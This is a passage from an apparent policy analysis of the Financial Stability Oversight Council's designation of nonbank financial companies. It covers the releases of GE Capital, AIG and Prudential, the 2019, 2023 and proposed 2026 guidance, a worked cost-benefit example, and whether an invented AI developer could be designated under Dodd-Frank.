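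The government might argue that Loper Bright applies less fully to designations. The Supreme Court based its decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to decide all relevant questions of law, while section 113 limits courts to deciding whether a designation was arbitrary and capricious. A designated company would likely reply that a designation based on a misreading of the Act is arbitrary. No court has decided the question, because the Council has not designated a company since Loper Bright.

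## How the other three designations ended

A court overturned MetLife's designation. The Council ended the designations of GE Capital, AIG and Prudential through its annual review, in which it decides whether a company still needs Federal Reserve supervision.

| Company | Released | Vote | Total assets, end of 2012 | Total assets at the review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | 28 June 2016 | Unanimous, one recusal | $549 billion | $265 billion | Down 52 percent |
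| AIG | 29 September 2017 | 6 to 3, one recusal | $549 billion | $498 billion | Down 9 percent |
| Prudential | 16 October 2018 | Unanimous | $709 billion | $832 billion | Up 17 percent |

### The annual review

The Council starts a review by writing to the company and inviting it to meet staff, who also consult the company's regulators. Lifting a designation, like making one, requires approval from two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the Treasury Secretary.

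In 2012 the Council said it expected these reviews to focus on material changes at the company or in its markets. That is sensible for a routine check, since it avoids arguing the whole case again every year. But it doesn't provide for what happens if the company stays much the same and the members come to believe that the original decision was wrong.

The reviews could also take much longer than a year. AIG's last review began in March 2016 and ended 18 months later, partly because the company asked for two extensions. Prudential's began in May 2016 and took well over two years.

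### GE Capital

GE Capital asked on 31 March 2016 to be released from its designation and was released within three months. It had disposed of about $272 billion in assets since 2012, including $87 billion in Synchrony, its consumer lending business. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) examined the three transmission channels and found much less danger in each.

| Channel | End of 2012 | Early 2016 |
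|---|---|---|
| Exposure | $43 billion of commercial paper; credit lines from 54 financial institutions | $5 billion of commercial paper; one credit line, from General Electric |
| Asset liquidation | $98 billion of short-term funding and $57 billion of highly liquid assets | $14 billion of short-term funding and $77 billion of highly liquid assets |
| Critical service | Loans to 243,000 commercial customers, 201,000 small businesses and 57 million consumers | Aircraft leasing, energy finance and finance for General Electric's industrial customers |

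In 2013 the Council feared that a default by GE Capital would push money market funds below one dollar a share. By the end of 2015 no money market fund held GE Capital's commercial paper. General Electric had also guaranteed or taken over most of GE Capital's debt, so lenders would lose money only if the parent could not pay. The Council acknowledged that this protection would be weaker if both companies were in trouble at once. General Electric's new credit line to GE Capital had a similar weakness, because General Electric could fund it by borrowing from 44 financial institutions.

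The change in funding did the most to reduce the risk of a fire sale. If all its short-term lenders had left in 2012, GE Capital would have been $41 billion short even after using up its liquid assets. By 2016, its liquid assets could cover both its short-term funding and the $43 billion of long-term debt due within a year, with about $20 billion left over. GE Capital also no longer lent to American consumers or small businesses, so its failure could not cut off their credit. It was still, however, a leading aircraft lessor.

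The Council still thought GE Capital might be hard to take through bankruptcy, and ending the designation left no US agency supervising the company as a whole. But the Council had good grounds for finding that the company's distress would now do much less damage. The vote was unanimous, with one member recused, according to Investment Executive's *GE Capital no longer a systemically important institution*. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew called designation "a two-way process" (quoted by Lofchie, in *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*).

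GE Capital gave four business reasons for its sales, including that its assets were worth more to other owners and that the market had become harder for finance companies that depend on wholesale funding. Designation was not among them, so the sales are imperfect evidence that the threat of designation makes companies safer.

### AIG

AIG had also shrunk by more than half since 2007, but mostly before its designation.

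| Measure | 2007 | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total debt | $176 billion | $73 billion | $31 billion |
| Securities lending liabilities | $82 billion | $8.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Net derivatives liabilities | $18 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |

The AIG unit that had sold the ruinous credit default swaps cut its derivatives from $1.6 trillion in face value at the end of 2008 to $127 billion at the end of 2012. By then AIG was no longer the company that had needed a rescue. But that change came before its designation, so it does not explain why AIG met the test in 2013 and no longer met it in 2017. After the designation, AIG sold its aircraft-leasing company and its mortgage insurer and reduced its debt, but about $24 billion of that reduction was the leasing company's own debt.

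There was still a danger that policyholders would withdraw their money and force AIG to sell bonds. Based on the percentages in the Financial Stability Oversight Council's explanation, customers could withdraw about $99 billion of annuities without paying AIG a surrender charge, although some would owe tax.

The Council had changed its estimate of how many customers would withdraw their money. In 2013 it looked at all the cash that customers could take out, and at a stress test adapted from the rating agency A.M. Best. In 2017 it added two historical examples. In the last quarter of 2008, customers cashed in AIG's individual fixed annuities at an annual rate of 35.8 percent, or about 9 percent in the quarter. In early 1990, customers of First Executive, an insurance group that failed the next year, withdrew about 20 percent of its annuities in a quarter. Both rates were well below the 50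 percent in a single month that A.M. Best's test assumes.

At the historical rates, people would withdraw $9 billion or $20 billion of every $100 billion of annuities over three months, compared with $50 billion in one month under the rating agency's test. The Council also gave more weight to the taxes and lost benefits that discourage people from withdrawing. It concluded that there was no significant risk of a forced sale that would disrupt markets.

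The examples of AIG and First Executive provide some evidence, but a run on AIG would probably be worse than either suggests. The government had rescued AIG in September 2008, and First Executive was much smaller and failed in calmer markets. The Council acknowledged these limits.

### The divided vote on AIG

Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017) lists six members who voted for release: the Treasury Secretary, the acting Comptroller of the Currency, the independent insurance member, and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the CFTC and the National Credit Union Administration. The heads of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency voted against. The SEC chair recused himself.

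Two-thirds of the ten members in office is seven votes. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin ruled that a recused member is not "then serving" for that vote, so six votes out of nine were enough (FSOC minutes). Melvin Watt of the housing agency objected that the Act requires seven, and that Mnuchin had made the ruling himself and then let a simple majority uphold it. Watt's reading fits the ordinary meaning of "serving" better, though it gives every recusal the effect of a vote against. Mnuchin's reading could also make designation easier. Under it, Prudential's 2013 designation would have survived the loss of one vote.

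The Financial Stability Oversight Council published the members' reasons for their votes. Martin Gruenberg, who headed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, gave the most detailed dissent on the risk AIG posed. He argued that AIG's customers could withdraw as much money as before and that its life insurance and annuity business had grown. The Council had reviewed AIG in 2014 and 2015 and kept it designated both times. Gruenberg also thought the failures of much smaller insurers, in milder conditions, were little guide to how AIG's customers would behave in a severe crisis.

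Richard Cordray of the consumer bureau contrasted AIG, which had become smaller because its business collapsed, with GE Capital, which had deliberately shrunk and made itself safer. This is a fair point about who deserves credit, but the test under the Act is how dangerous a company is now, regardless of why it shrank.

Watt accepted that AIG no longer met the distress standard. He dissented because the Council had never separately assessed it under the activities standard, which can apply to a healthy company. GAO had complained about the same omission three years earlier. Watt (2018) repeated the objection for Prudential in *Views of the Director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency*, but he voted to release the company because he believed it would not meet the activities standard either.

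Members of the majority also disagreed on some points. Mark McWatters of the credit union agency believed designation had achieved its purpose and that the newer analysis of fire sales was probably more accurate. Keith Noreika, the acting Comptroller, opposed designating individual companies at all. Roy Woodall, the insurance member, wanted AIG released but found the Council's focus on recent changes confusing and possibly inconsistent with the Act, whose only test is whether a company could pose a threat.

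### Prudential

Prudential was larger at its release than at its designation. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2018) conceded that Prudential's market shares were stable, that capital markets' total exposure to the company had changed little, and that its hundreds of legal entities would still make it hard to wind up.

Some things had improved. Prudential's equity had risen from $39 billion to $54 billion, and its assets, excluding separate accounts, had fallen from 11.6 to 9.7 times equity. It held more assets it could sell easily. New Jersey had gained the power to supervise the whole group. In the Council's fire-sale model, which estimates how much one firm's sales would hurt others, Prudential's effect relative to other large financial institutions was smaller than in 2012.

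But the decision relied heavily on the new approach to policyholder withdrawals that the Council had used for AIG. The Council again found no "significant risk" that forced sales would disrupt important markets. This wording involved some judgment of likelihood, which the Council had insisted, when it designated MetLife, that it did not need to make.

Outsiders cannot properly check the new estimates. Money and Banking's *Taking the Sock out of FSOC* (2018) counted nearly 700 redactions in the Council's explanation, and the redacted information includes the amounts policyholders could withdraw.

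### Kress's case against the release

The law professor Jeremy Kress argues in *The Last SIFI* that releasing Prudential was both unwise and illegal. He cites the Council's own data, which show that Prudential's repurchase agreements (short-term loans secured by bonds) had grown by 45 percent, its derivatives by 37 percent and its securities lending by 13 percent. All three had spread losses in the financial crisis. In his view, Prudential gambled that it could keep its business and wait for a friendlier Council.

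The timing is consistent with Prudential waiting for new Council members. Nine days after the 2016 presidential election, it asked the Council to delay its decision until the MetLife appeal was over. A year later, with new members in office, it asked the Council to resume. But waiting for the appeal was also a reasonable legal strategy, even though it prolonged compliance costs that Prudential estimated at $135 million a year.

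Kress's first legal argument is that the Council broke its own procedures. The Council had said its reviews would focus on material changes, yet it released Prudential mainly because it disagreed with its own 2013 assumptions. He compares this with the MetLife case, which the Council lost because it departed from its guidance.

The Council answered that it had considered both the changes since 2013 and additional analysis. Its argument is stronger. Saying that reviews will "focus" on changes leaves room to consider other factors, and on Kress's reading a company designated by mistake could never leave unless it changed. But the Council should have been more candid. The American Action Forum observed that the Council stopped short of saying Prudential should never have been designated.

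Kress also criticizes the evidence. He shares Gruenberg's objections to the historical withdrawal rates and adds that the Council knew little about the assumptions behind A.M. Best's test. That complaint is weaker, because the test assumes far more withdrawals than occurred in the historical examples. The Council also did try to model fire sales itself, contrary to his claim, although its model did not predict how many customers would leave.

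His best point concerns SRISK, an estimate of how much capital a firm would lack after a severe fall in the stock market. Prudential ranked third among US financial companies on this measure, behind Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. The Council dismissed the measure because it might not capture links to other firms and did not suit the long-term business of insurance. Yet a year earlier, the Council had cited a low SRISK score in support of releasing AIG, another insurer. The Council may have been right to distrust SRISK, but it needed to explain why the measure was useful for one insurer and not the other.

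Finally, Kress claims that the Council ignored how much other regulators already supervised Prudential, which is one of the factors in the Act. That is overstated, because the Council described New Jersey's new powers over the group and consulted several state regulators. A more serious question is whether a state can replace the Federal Reserve as supervisor of an $832 billion international company.

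No court has ruled on these arguments, and Prudential had no reason to challenge its own release.

### Did the company change, or the Council?

The Council clearly released GE Capital because the company had reduced its risk. Lew chaired the Council at both the designation and the release, and most of the dangers it had described in 2013 were gone. Prudential was released mainly because the Council changed its judgment. The company's lower leverage helped, but the Council would probably have kept the designation if it had still used its 2013 assumptions about policyholders.

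AIG's case falls between the other two. The company had sold businesses and cut its debt, but its release also required the Council to take a new view of policyholders. Three members who had voted to designate AIG in 2013 were still on the Council in 2017. Gruenberg and Cordray wanted to keep the designation, and Woodall did not. Gruenberg and Cordray had both left their posts by the time the Council voted unanimously on Prudential.

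A council needs to be able to correct its mistakes, but companies that expect it to reverse their designations have less reason to change their businesses. Release from designation also came without lasting conditions. GE Capital could have returned to heavy short-term borrowing, and the Council would have had to begin a new designation to bring it back under Federal Reserve supervision.

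## How the guidance changed in 2019, 2023 and 2026

Each administration since 2012 has written its own guidance on designation. The Council issued the first text in 2012, replaced it in December 2019 and again in November 2023, and proposed in March 2026 to bring back most of the 2019 version. Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the two-thirds vote and the company's right to a hearing stayed the same throughout.

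| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of tools | No fixed order | Activities first, single companies only if that fails | No fixed order | Activities first, single companies only if that fails |
| Likelihood of distress | Three of six categories measured "vulnerability", but the Council assumed distress | Council estimates it | Council does not estimate it | Council estimates it, but need not find distress likely |
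| Cost-benefit test | None | Benefits must justify costs | None | Benefits must justify costs, including costs to growth and economic security |
| Meaning of "threat to financial stability" | "Significant damage" to the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy | Could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy |
| Off-ramp | None in the text; earlier notice from 2015 | Company learns of the risks early and can reduce them | Much as in 2019 | Council also identifies remedies and expects a fix within 180 days |
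| Stages of review | Three | Two | Two | Two |

In its 2019 guidance, the Council adopted much of what the court had demanded in the MetLife case. It promised to estimate how likely a company was to fall into distress, and to designate it only if the benefits justified the costs. It also promised to look first for risky products and practices across the market, ask existing regulators to deal with them, and consider a single company only if that did not work. It expected to consider single companies only rarely, for example when a dangerous practice lay outside every regulator's authority.

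The Council also dropped the numerical thresholds it had used to screen companies since 2012. This eliminated a stage of the process, but companies lost the only part of the test they could check against their own accounts.

The 2023 guidance (Federal Register, 2023) removed the activities-first rule, the estimate of likelihood and the cost-benefit test. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had complained that a designation under the 2019 text could take six years. The Council also wanted to choose whichever tool suited a risk, whether the risk came from a common practice or from one firm.

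The Council designated no company under either text. The lower bar of 2023 had been in place for 14 months when the administration changed, less time than the Council had spent on MetLife. Members' views of the right bar have also changed. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, voted for the 2023 guidance, and the FSOC minutes of March 2026 record his support for replacing it with a "very high" bar.

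### "Severe damage"

The March 2026 notice in the Federal Register distinguishes between a "risk" and a "threat" to financial stability, two terms in the Dodd-Frank Act. A risk could do significant damage to the wider economy, and the Council would respond by working with regulators. Designation would require a threat, which could do severe damage. The Council argues that the terms should mean different things because the Act uses them in different sections. It adds that it can set a high bar for designation because it has many other tools.

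This leaves a gap when a company's failure would do significant but not severe damage and its regulator declines to act. The Council could write to the regulator and publish a recommendation, but it could not compel anyone to act.

The proposal sets no numerical threshold for "significant" or "severe" damage. It does not indicate, for example, which term would describe a recession that reduced US output by 1 percent for a year, a loss of roughly $300 billion. The Council asked the public to suggest criteria. Under its 2012 guidance, the Council had to show only significant damage, and the judge in the MetLife case found that it had not shown even that.

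The 2026 proposal would help the Council in one respect, by adding contagion to the three channels for spreading distress listed in the 2012 guidance. In contagion, investors flee firms that merely resemble the one in trouble. The Council tried to make this argument within its analysis of exposures in MetLife's case, where the judge wanted to see actual losses. A separate channel would let the Council argue contagion apart from exposures, although it would still need evidence that investors would behave this way.

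### Growth and economic security

The Council would also consider "impediments to economic growth and economic security" when looking for risks. It defines economic security as the country's ability to preserve "fiscal capacity, productive dynamism, and access to critical resources and markets". According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), none of the earlier texts included this consideration.

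The Council would consider economic growth both when it looks for risks and when it weighs a designation. It could treat burdensome regulation as a danger to financial stability in its own right, and it would count lost growth as a cost of designation. The Council reasons that burdensome rules can make credit scarce or expensive, and that a weak economy weakens the financial system.

That is partly true, since people who lose their jobs stop repaying their loans. But financial risks often build up while growth is strong. Mortgage lending supported the American economy in the years before 2008, and a council that counted this in the lending's favor would have had another reason to leave it alone. The proposal includes no method for weighing growth this year against a crisis in ten years.

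The Council would make two smaller changes to its list of vulnerabilities, the features of the financial system that make a shock worse. It would add high asset valuations, because a sharp fall in prices hurts everyone who holds the assets. It would remove "destabilizing activities", a category from 2023, because the definition was circular. The objection is reasonable, since the category does little to help the Council identify which activities are destabilizing.

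### Written requests and the 180 days

If the Council applied the new process to Calder Life, the invented insurer with $12 billion of securities lending, it would start by examining securities lending by life insurers in general, not Calder itself. It would ask what could set off trouble, how the trouble would spread, how much it would harm the financial system, and whether it would significantly damage the wider economy.

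If the answers were worrying, the Council would turn to the existing regulators. Most of this work would be informal and private. But the proposal adds a formal step, in which the Council would notify a regulator of the risk in writing and ask for a written reply by a set date. The regulator would have to describe what it planned to do, what effect it expected and how long it would take.

Such a letter makes it harder for an agency to ignore a problem or assume that another agency is dealing with it, but it does not make the agency act. If the reply was inadequate, the Council could issue a public recommendation under section 120, which is not binding either. Before doing so, it would have to seek public comments and make sure that either the regulator or the Council analysed the costs and benefits. The Council could also use section 120 without writing a letter first.

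The Council would consider Calder itself only if all this failed to deal with the risk. It would notify the company at least 60 days before voting on whether to begin an in-depth review. Calder could meet staff, see a list of the main public sources they were using and submit its own evidence. The Council would then identify steps that Calder or its regulators could take. It might suggest that Calder halve its securities lending and keep the cash in Treasury bonds. The Council "generally expects" companies and regulators to fix material risks within 180 days.

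The 180 days are an expectation, not a binding deadline. The text does not specify when the period begins, and it allows extra time for any administrative procedures that a remedy requires. For a new federal rule, those procedures alone can take more than a year. If Calder did nothing, the Council could begin the in-depth review, but it would still have to complete that review, propose a designation, offer a hearing and vote again.

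The off-ramp is nevertheless one of the better ideas in the proposal. MetLife complained for years that it did not know what it would have to change to avoid designation. A company that receives a specific list of changes can decide whether they are worth making. If it makes them, the public gets a safer company months or years earlier than it would through designation. But a company could make the changes, wait for the Council to close its review, and then reverse them. The proposal does not provide for monitoring afterwards, though the Council could open a new review.

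### One document instead of two

In 2023 the Council put its method for analysing risks in a separate document, the Analytic Framework. The proposal would fold that method back into the guidance. Sullivan & Cromwell points out that this would make the method subject to a rule the Council adopted in 2019. The rule requires the Council to publish a proposal and invite comments before changing the guidance. It does not cover the Analytic Framework, which the Council can change without taking those steps.

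A future council that wanted to make designation easier would therefore have to go through public comment on the method as well as the procedure. That process took about seven months in 2023. The delay is tolerable in quiet times, but a new council that arrived during a crisis would have to use its predecessor's definitions or give a reasoned explanation for departing from them. The proposal acknowledges the need for such an explanation, which is the lesson of the MetLife case. It would leave the Council's emergency power unchanged.

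### Working the cost-benefit test

Under the proposal, the Council would designate a company only if the expected benefits to financial stability justified the expected costs. The main benefit is making a crisis less likely or less severe. A simple version of the calculation multiplies the company's chance of failing in a given year by the damage its failure would do and by the share of that chance that supervision would remove.

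The table compares two invented companies that differ only in how likely they are to fail. For either company, a failure would cost the economy $500 billion, Federal Reserve supervision would cut the chance of failure by one-fifth, and designation would cost $0.2 billion a year.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure each year | 0.5 percent | 0.05 percent |
| Expected loss each year without designation | $2.5 billion | $0.25 billion |
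| Expected loss that supervision prevents | $0.5 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Cost of designation | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Net benefit | $0.3 billion | –$0.15 billion |

The Council should designate company A but not company B. The answer changes at a 0.2 percent yearly chance of failure, or one failure every 500 years on average.

Nobody can measure such a small probability well. A company with a 0.5 percent chance of failing each year has a 78 percent chance of surviving for 50 years, and one with a 0.05 percent chance of failing each year has a 98 percent chance. Fifty years without a failure is therefore weak evidence of which kind of company it is. Pooling companies' records helps less than it might, because there are few companies of this size and they tend to get into trouble at the same time.

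The Council suggests using market prices, accounting ratios and academic models instead. One such measure, distance to default, measures how unusual a fall in the value of a company's assets would have to be to bring them down to the level of its debts. These measures can rank companies, but they tend to indicate low risk until shortly before a crisis. AIG still had a double-A credit rating from Standard & Poor's at the beginning of September 2008.

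The proposal could also lead the Council to overestimate the benefit. The Council would estimate the likelihood of distress while taking into account a period of general financial stress and a weak economy, which gives a much higher chance of failure than in an average year. If company A has a 10 percent chance of failing in a crisis, and a crisis occurs one year in 20, its yearly chance is 0.5 percent (ignoring failures in normal years). If the Council used the 10 percent figure, it would estimate the benefit at $10 billion a year instead of $0.5 billion.

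The other inputs are just as uncertain. If company B's failure would cost $5 trillion, which is within the range of estimates for the whole 2008 crisis, designating it would be worth $0.5 billion a year and would easily pass the test. The one-fifth reduction is also a guess, because the Council has never had a designated insurer under finished rules and so has no record of what such rules achieve.

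The costs of designation are hard to estimate in advance because the Federal Reserve writes a company's standards only after the Council designates it. For a company that resembles a bank, the Council could use the costs that banks with at least $250 billion in assets already bear. The proposal offers no equivalent for insurers. It does note that higher capital requirements are not a pure loss. Part of what shareholders give up benefits taxpayers and the company's creditors, so the gain to MetLife's shareholders when the company escaped designation does not measure what the country saved.

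The Council would also consider whether designation made credit or other financial products scarcer. It expects little effect in a market with many competitors, because other firms would step in, but the effect could be large in a concentrated market. A company's dominance of its market would therefore count against designating it. Under the Council's own analysis of danger, dominance would also count in favor, because the failure of a dominant company would do the most harm through the loss of a critical service.

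The Council has tried to make the test workable. It would quantify benefits and costs only when it reasonably could, use ranges, and explain any gaps. It would not have to find that distress was "reasonably likely". Benefits would only have to "justify" costs, a looser word than "exceed". A council that wanted to designate a company could probably meet this test.

In court, a company could challenge every input and argue that the Council had broken its promise to quantify what it could. The Council would do better to publish the break-even point, 0.2 percent in this example, and explain why it believed the company was above it. Regulators can discuss that question sensibly, but they do not know enough to give a single estimate for a once-in-centuries event.

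### The costs the Council concedes

US agencies have to analyse the effects of significant regulatory actions. In the analysis of its own proposal, the Council acknowledges that delay is one of the main drawbacks, because starting with activities and performing a cost-benefit analysis may hold up the response to a danger that designation would have dealt with more effectively. It also acknowledges that changing its approach again creates uncertainty for markets.

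The Council also admits that work on activities may be less targeted than action against one company when several agencies have to coordinate. It acknowledges that the off-ramp could raise costs if a company carries out only part of what the Council suggests or if regulators take longer than expected.

The Council concluded that the benefits justify these costs, but it did not quantify either. It explained that financial stability is hard to measure because it depends on rare events and how people respond to them. That is fair, and the same difficulty applies to the analysis the Council would have to perform for every designation. The notice gives a precise estimate only for paperwork, which the Council expects to take 20 hours a year for one company, although MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages.

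Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, concludes that the proposal would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation". The proposal is clearly meant to do this. Whether that is a good aim depends on how well the Council can control risks without designating any firms.

### The case for starting with activities

The Council gave two main reasons in 2019 and repeated them in 2026. One is fairness between competitors. If Calder has to hold more capital against its securities lending and its rivals do not, customers and borrowers will move to the rivals. Calder shrinks, but the financial system has about as much securities lending as before, perhaps at firms with less supervision. A rule for all life insurers avoids this.

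The other reason is that the Federal Reserve mostly knows banks, while insurance regulators know insurance products and the SEC knows investment funds. Travis Hill, the chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told the Council in March 2026 that he doubted whether standards designed for large banks could work for such varied businesses. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, had been one of the lawyers and consultants who helped MetLife in 2014. He called the company's designation one of the worst abuses of government power he had seen in his career.

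Jeremy Kress, Patricia McCoy and Daniel Schwarcz replied to the 2019 approach in *Regulating Entities and Activities* (2019). They argue that the two methods are complements and that the Council was wrong to treat them as substitutes. Some risks arise from a practice that many firms share, but a regulator that studies one activity at a time will miss those that arise from the way a single firm combines its activities.

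At AIG, for example, separate rules on securities lending and swaps might each have limited some losses, but only someone looking at the whole company could have seen that both businesses might need cash in the same week. A plan for orderly bankruptcy also makes sense only for a company as a whole.

Their other objection is that an activities-based approach needs a regulator that can impose a rule on everyone who carries out the activity, while authority in the United States is divided among federal agencies and the states. Many of these regulators have no mandate to protect the financial system as a whole, and the Council can only make recommendations to them. Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz conclude that an activities-based approach would need substantial reforms before it could do its part to protect the system.

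The argument is persuasive about what activity rules miss, but less so about whether designation fills the gap, because regulators still have to pick the right firms. Schwarcz himself had conceded, in his defence of designation with David Zaring, that they cannot do this reliably. The fairness argument is also limited, because two firms that sell the same product may pose different dangers if one is fifty times larger or borrows far more. Treating them differently is then not a distortion, because it reflects a difference in risk, as higher premiums for riskier drivers do.

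### What the Council achieved through activities

The longest test is money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and whose shares people treat almost as cash. After Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, one large fund's shares fell below a dollar, investors pulled their money out of similar funds, and the Treasury had to guarantee the funds. The obvious remedy was a new SEC rule, but in August 2012 SEC chair Mary Schapiro announced that she did not have the votes for one.

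In November 2012 the Council proposed to recommend money market fund reforms to the SEC under section 120, including a floating share price and a capital buffer. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner had also urged the members to consider designation in case the SEC still did nothing. In July 2014 the SEC adopted its own rules, which MetLife later cited in court. They let a fund suspend withdrawals if its liquid assets fell too low. The Council never finalized its recommendation.

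In two weeks of March 2020, investors withdrew about 30 percent of the money in publicly offered institutional funds that held corporate debt, and the Federal Reserve again had to lend to support the market. The 2014 rules probably made matters worse, because investors hurried to leave before a fund reached the point where it could suspend withdrawals. The SEC removed that trigger in 2023 and required some funds to charge fees when withdrawals are heavy.

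This record partly supports both sides. Designation would have been a poor fit for money market funds because the danger came from hundreds of similar funds, not from one company. But the activities-based approach took six years to produce a rule, and the rule failed its first serious test. The SEC acted only after the Council threatened to bypass it. If the threat of designation helped persuade the SEC to act, making designation harder also weakens the milder tools.

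The Council's main public exercise under the 2019 text went more smoothly. In 2020 it reviewed the secondary mortgage market, where investors buy home loans from lenders. Two companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, dominate that market, so the Council was largely reviewing two firms rather than an activity. It concluded that they needed more capital, roughly as much as their regulator had already proposed, and the regulator adopted a stricter rule later that year. The regulator had full authority over both companies and already wanted to act, which is rarely the case with the problems the Council faces.

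Nonbank mortgage servicers are a harder case. A servicer collects homeowners' payments and passes them on to investors. If homeowners stop paying, the servicer often has to advance the money itself for months. Unlike banks, nonbank servicers cannot borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency, and they rely on credit lines that their lenders can withdraw. In 2020, when millions of borrowers paused their payments, federal housing agencies limited how long servicers had to make advances and offered some servicers emergency funding.

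In a May 2024 report, the Council found that nonbanks held the servicing rights to more than half of American mortgage balances. It recommended stricter state requirements, more power for federal housing agencies, and a fund, which Congress would have to create, to keep failing servicers operating. The Council chose not to designate a servicer, even though its 2023 guidance had made designation easier by removing the duty to start with activities. Its main recommendations depended on state governments and Congress, neither of which has to follow its advice.

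In March 2026, William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, cited the same nonbank mortgage companies as a reason to avoid designation. According to the FSOC minutes, he warned that disruption to them could have "disastrous implications" for Americans. He meant disruption by regulators. But if disrupting these companies would be disastrous, their failure would be too, and the Council would make much the same argument for designating one.

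Across these cases, the activities-based approach worked best where one regulator had authority over the whole activity and was willing to use it. It worked slowly where the regulator was reluctant, and it produced mostly advice where authority was divided among regulators. The new written requests would put some pressure on a reluctant regulator but would not help where no regulator has sufficient power over the activity.

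### The inspectors general's audit

In March 2024 CIGFO, the council of inspectors general, began auditing whether the 2023 guidance was adequate to address threats to financial stability. The audit, published on 30 July 2026, did not reach an answer because the Financial Stability Oversight Council had by then proposed to replace the guidance, and the auditors decided not to assess a process that was about to change.

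The Council's designations committee never met during the five-year audit period, which covered almost all the time the 2019 guidance was in effect and the first eight months of the 2023 guidance. In a questionnaire, the member agencies told the auditors that the Council could do its job without the meetings and that the 2023 process supported its work. These agencies sit on the Council, so they are less likely to judge it critically. The 2023 process was also untested, because no company had gone through it.

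The audit shows a practical drawback of rewriting the guidance often. The Council has now replaced, or proposed to replace, two sets of guidance without using either to designate a company, so nobody can learn from experience whether the 2019 cost-benefit test made designation too hard or the 2023 guidance made it too easy.

### Supporters, critics and a bill in Congress

All the voting members present in March 2026 approved the proposal, but not all for the same reasons. Paul Atkins, the chairman of the SEC, thought designation was a mistake in the Dodd-Frank Act that only Congress could correct. Lise Kruse, a nonvoting member who regulates banks and other lenders in North Dakota, wanted a lasting process that all sides could accept. She pointed out that states are the main supervisors of many nonbank companies and asked the Council to treat consulting the states as a strength.

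In *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), ICI, the fund industry's trade association, welcomed the proposal as much needed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and a Joint Trades Coalition (2026) of business associations submitted comments dated 14 May, the deadline.

The best-known criticism dates from 2019, when the Council first proposed most of these changes. Two former chairs of the Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, and two former Treasury Secretaries, Timothy Geithner and Jacob Lew, wrote to the Treasury that the changes looked procedural but would substantially weaken the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. They feared the Council would no longer be able to stop risks from building up at large nonbank companies. Three of the four had chaired the Council or sat on it when it made its designations, so they were defending their own work but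 also knew how long a designation took without the extra steps.

Congress may settle part of the argument by requiring the Council to consider alternatives before designating a company, such as action by the company's regulator or by the company itself. The House passed a bill with this requirement, the Financial Stability Oversight Council Improvement Act (H.R. 3682), in February 2026, and the Senate has a companion bill, S. 3578. ICI urged the Senate to pass the legislation.

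The bill would write into law part of what the Council promised in its 2019 guidance, so a later council could not undo it by revising the guidance. It would also strengthen companies' position in court, because the Council could no longer reply, as it did to MetLife, that the Act does not require it to consider alternatives. A company could ask a judge to overturn its designation because the Council had dismissed an alternative too quickly, but nobody has a comparable right to sue if the Council relies on an alternative that proves too weak.

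The Council was still working toward a final version of its proposed guidance in July 2026, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), and had not published one by early December. The 2023 guidance, with its lower bar for designation and no cost-benefit test, therefore remained in force, although the Council had voted unanimously to propose replacing it.

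## Whether existing law lets the Council reach AI companies

Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets the Council designate only nonbank financial companies. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, is not one if it earns its money from software and computing. The 2023 guidance made designation easier, but no guidance can extend designation to companies the Act doesn't cover. The Council can still affect a frontier developer indirectly, through the developer's payment business, its customers in finance and its lenders.

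### Why a developer fails the 85 percent test

Arden, an invented AI developer, has $40 billion in annual revenue and $100 billion in assets. Under the U.S. Code, it would be eligible for designation only if at least 85 percent of either its revenue or its assets were financial. The Federal Reserve lists financial activities in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Financial Activities for Purposes of Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2016). The list begins with lending, exchanging, transferring, investing for others or safeguarding money or securities, followed by insuring.

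Arden earns $22 billion from chatbot subscriptions and $16 billion from companies that build its models into their own software. The other $2 billion comes from tools that process banks' transactions and from fees on payments it handles. Only that $2 billion, or 5 percent of Arden's revenue, is plausibly financial. If the rest of its business stayed the same, Arden would need about $215 billion of financial revenue to reach 85 percent.

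Arden also falls well short of the threshold on assets. It has $60 billion of chips and data centres, $30 billion in cash and Treasury bonds, and $10 billion of other property. Even if all the cash and bonds counted as financial assets, which is doubtful, they would make up only 30 percent of the total.

The Council's best counterargument is that AI models process data, and that some data processing is a financial activity. *Data processing*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, allows a national bank to process data for others as part of the business of banking if the data is banking, financial or economic. In a rule that took effect in January 2004, the Federal Reserve called other data processing and technology work "nonfinancial". Helping a student with chemistry or writing code for a game would therefore not count as financial. A specialist AI company that sold only to banks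 and insurers might pass the test, but a company that sells to everyone would not. Since Loper Bright, a judge would not have to defer to the Council on this question.

The Council could instead look for an eligible company within Arden's group or among its financiers. A payments subsidiary might qualify. A company that borrows money to buy chips and leases them to Arden might also qualify, because some leases that work like loans count as financial. The Federal Reserve would then supervise that company's capital and debts but would have no authority over how Arden trains its models.

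The activities standard in section 113 would otherwise suit an important AI supplier well, because it covers concentration and interconnectedness.

### Two risks that need different remedies

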